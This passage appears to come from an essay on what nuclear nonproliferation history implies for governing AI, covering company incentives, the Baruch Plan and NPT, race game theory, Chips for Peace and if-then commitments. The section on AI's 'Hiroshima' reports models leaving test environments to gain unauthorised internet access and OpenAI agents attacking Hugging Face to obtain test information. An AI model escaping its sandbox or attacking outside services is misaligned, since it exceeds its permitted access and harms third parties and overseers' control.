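Governments could also negotiate a boundary for AI, but they would lack the stable measure that nuclear negotiators had. Laboratories in different countries can test how enriched a uranium sample is and get the same answer. Regulators can count the compute used to train a model, but a given amount of compute produces more capability every year. They can also test the model for dangerous skills, which is closer to what matters, but the result depends on the choice of tests and on how hard the testers try to draw out those skills. A developer who wants a low score can choose weak tests or make little effort.

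### What companies would gain or lose

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and their armed forces still guard nuclear arsenals, whereas private companies develop most AI. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two.

Gibbons, in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the incentives around AI differ from those around nuclear weapons. The Pentagon tries to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, which it calls "surety", while AI companies make money by distributing their products quickly and widely. Their chief executives decide which models to release and answer to investors, whereas voters can remove an American president.

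But a company can have a commercial reason to support some forms of denial. A company that sells access to a closed model would lose sales if a thief put the weights online, so it already has a reason to guard them. Turning away suspicious customers, however, costs it some revenue. Companies that publish their weights would lose the most from denial, because they use free models to attract users who would otherwise go to a better-known rival.

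Some companies have held back models at their own expense. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5 only to trusted users, so that those users could fix weaknesses in their software, and OpenAI delayed the release of its most advanced model. Pressure to be less careful can also come from governments. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance, the Defense Department labelled it a "supply chain risk", which the courts have called unlawful.

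Private ownership may even help a government that has decided to act. The government can license a company, fine it or order it to stop, and nobody can do that to a sovereign state. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. Domestic rules would be enough to make a country's own companies guard their weights and check their customers, but they would not stop its residents from downloading a model that a foreign company had published. Preventing that would require cooperation between governments, above all the United States and China, which according to Klyman and Piliero control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI.

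### Why the Baruch Plan failed and the NPT succeeded

The United States and the Soviet Union failed in their first attempt to agree on how to control nuclear weapons. In early 1946, when only the Americans had the bomb, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an official study, proposed that an international body should control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this to the United Nations in June. He added the conditions that no country could veto the punishment of a violator and that the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place.

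The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, summarised in Hatz's review, conclude that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Stalin would have had to admit inspectors and stop his own programme while the Americans still had their weapons, and even after disarming, the Americans would have known how to make more. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in the review, add other causes, including excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

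By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. Moscow was especially worried about West Germany. Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only then. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what a stable situation would look like and what they would gain from restraint.

The NPT did not require either superpower to stop building weapons, and an agreement to deny AI to criminals and terrorists would not require the United States or China to slow down. It would be a much smaller concession than the pause that some people in the industry now want. However, a ban on publishing weights would hurt China's companies more, because they publish the leading open-weight models while the best American models are mostly closed already. Beijing could see such a ban as another Baruch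 Plan. Still, the export rules that China drafted in October 2026 suggest that it has its own reasons for limiting what its companies release. If so, the two governments may already share an interest like the one behind the NPT.

A mutual slowdown is a harder problem. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating, whatever the other does, though both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both cheated. Kluth notes that players who meet repeatedly can reach stability, as the superpowers did.

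How easily they do so depends on how fast each would catch the other. Suppose each side gets *R* per round when both hold back, *P* when both race, and *T* when it races and the other does not. Suppose also that cheating goes unnoticed for *k* rounds and then ends cooperation for good. Holding back pays if

δ^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

where δ is how much each side values the next round compared with this one. Take *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *T* = 5. If each side notices cheating after one round, δ has to be at least 0.5, but if it takes four rounds, δ has to be at least 0.84. If the winner of an AI race could expect a lasting lead, *T* might be 20, and the two figures would rise to 0.89 and 0.97. A government that thinks the race will be over in a few years does not value later rounds that highly.

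Kluth prefers to compare the race to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He finds this more frightening, because the players can lose control of events. But restraint should be easier in one respect, because a driver who is sure that the other will not swerve does better to swerve and lose than to crash. Leaders who believed that an uncontrolled race would end in catastrophe would therefore have a reason to hold back even if their rivals did not. Kluth quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests that Trump does not see the race this way.

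The two governments took a first step in September 2026. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline helped leaders talk in an emergency but did not deny any country nuclear technology. The NPT opened for signature five years later, and AI changes a great deal in five years.

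Four days after that announcement, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A company can leave it without notice, while a state leaving the NPT must give three months' notice.

Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing a stronger rule from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. A government that was responsible for harm done with a model published on its territory would have a good reason to examine the model before publication. But it would be hard to prove which model an attacker had used, especially if he ran it on his own computer.

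### Whether AI has had its Hiroshima

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that some of their models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a test.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that these incidents probably won't produce lasting political pressure for oversight, because they are remote from most people's lives, they have not caused large-scale harm, and their significance is still unclear. AI has not had a moment like the atomic bombings of 1945, which in the essay's view turned fear into political action. The essay adds that waiting for such a moment would be too dangerous.

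The incidents have alarmed people inside the industry, though. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged companies to "pace the frontier" by voluntarily slowing down so that regulators can catch up. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* describes several weeks of warnings from employees and executives that AI is running far ahead of people's ability to control it, and compares these warnings to those of scientists in the 1940s.

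This is some evidence against the essay, because the companies with the most to lose from a slowdown are now among those asking for one. But the essay was about public pressure, and this is not evidence of that. A leading company may also benefit from rules that hold back its rivals. The warnings mostly concern how fast companies build AI and whether they can control it, and someone who wants a slower race may have no view on whether a Chinese company should publish its weights.

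Hiroshima's effect on nonproliferation is also easy to exaggerate. Days after the bombing, Freda Kirchwey, then editor of *The Nation*, called for a powerful international body to take charge of the bomb. A book of essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others with the same message became a bestseller in 1946. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed anyway. The IAEA was founded only in 1957, and the NPT opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the shock convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

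Some leaders concluded from Hiroshima that their countries needed the bomb. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested one within twenty years. An AI disaster might have the same effect, especially if it showed how much damage an advanced model could do to an enemy. The public would demand safety, and some governments would decide that the safest course was to own the most powerful model.

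### What researchers take from the nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed research that looks to nuclear history for lessons about AI. She found that many researchers who discuss an "IAEA for AI" spend much of their effort explaining why it would not work without changes. They point out that monitoring and enforcement would be difficult and that AI develops faster than institutions do.

Researchers have also adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed. In the version by Hendrycks and colleagues, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each power holds back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. This form of deterrence would not stop a criminal from misusing a downloaded model.

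Others use the 1940s to show that drastic proposals can be taken seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when great powers discussed avoiding an arms race and influential people considered giving up the American nuclear monopoly. Emery-Xu and colleagues return to the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control and propose an "NPT+" that would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, set norms for its use, and give everyone a share of the benefits.

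Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useful despite their differences, because it helps to know in advance that a policy will fail. That is true, but a past failure is a warning only if the two cases are similar enough. The Baruch Plan is relevant to AI only if China would judge an unequal offer today roughly as Stalin did in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that the plan is a single case.

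Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, while Klyman and Piliero favour promises about behaviour, like the one Presidents Obama and Xi made in 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking. Such rules can be very useful between governments and companies that mostly want to comply, but they offer little protection against attackers, who have not agreed to them.

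### What other countries could be offered

If the leading powers agreed to withhold the most dangerous AI, they would still have to persuade everyone else to cooperate. The nuclear bargain gave countries civilian technology in return for forgoing the bomb. It goes back to Atoms for Peace, the plan President Eisenhower presented to the United Nations in December 1953. Röhrlich points out that, besides preventing the spread of weapons, Eisenhower wanted to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks, draw public attention away from its military side, and give the United States a leading role in the new order.

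Atoms for Peace helped to create the IAEA, but Hatz writes in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* that it also sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases. The reactor that produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test dates from the Atoms for Peace years. The United States also supplied Iran's first research reactor, which started up in 1967 on highly enriched fuel. Suppliers were providing reactors and training more than a decade before the NPT required its members to put all their nuclear material under inspection, and by then they could not take the knowledge back. Scholars, including Fuhrmann and Miller, still disagree about how often such help led to weapons.

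Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) applies the same idea to AI. Hatz lists the three commitments that its members would make:

- They would regulate the development of the most advanced AI at home to reduce its risks.
- They would share the benefits of AI widely.
- They would act together to keep chips and other essential inputs from countries that did not take part.

Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has proposed something similar, in which only countries with good enough regulation at home could own powerful chips.

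A country would join such a club if membership gave it more than it could get outside. In the 1970s, a country that wanted a power reactor had few suppliers to choose from. Today, a country that wants a capable AI model can download one that trails the best by perhaps four to eight months. A club that offered only access to models would therefore give members a lead of a few months in return for accepting inspections and rules. The offer would be worth more if members first stopped their own companies from publishing weights, but a large country outside the club could undo that by allowing publication.

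Chips would make a better offer, because nobody can download them and a country needs a great many to run AI for its hospitals, schools and companies. But by supplying them, the club could repeat the mistake of Atoms for Peace. A chip that a government received for its hospitals will run an unrestricted model just as well, whereas a reactor that burns low-enriched fuel is a poor source of weapons material.

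Hatz and her co-author see other obstacles. AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material, so it is hard to say what members would give up. The leading countries are competing so intensely that others may not believe their promises to put safety first. Withholding chips could deepen the division between blocs and provoke the race it is meant to prevent. Critics have long complained that the nuclear system divides the world into haves and have-nots, and a club of chip-owning countries would invite the same complaint.

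One proposal is to build an agreement on "if-then commitments". Developers and governments would agree in advance on a list of dangerous capabilities. If tests found one of them in a model, the developer would have to stop or add safeguards. Otherwise it could carry on. For example, a developer might promise not to publish a model's weights if the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. This has an advantage over a chip embargo, since it applies the same rule to every country and imposes no restrictions until a danger appears.

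The company then bears the whole cost at once, after it has spent heavily on a model and when it has the most to lose by admitting what the tests found. Someone outside the company would probably have to run the tests. For open-weight models, the tests would also have to take place before publication and cover what an attacker could achieve by training the model further.
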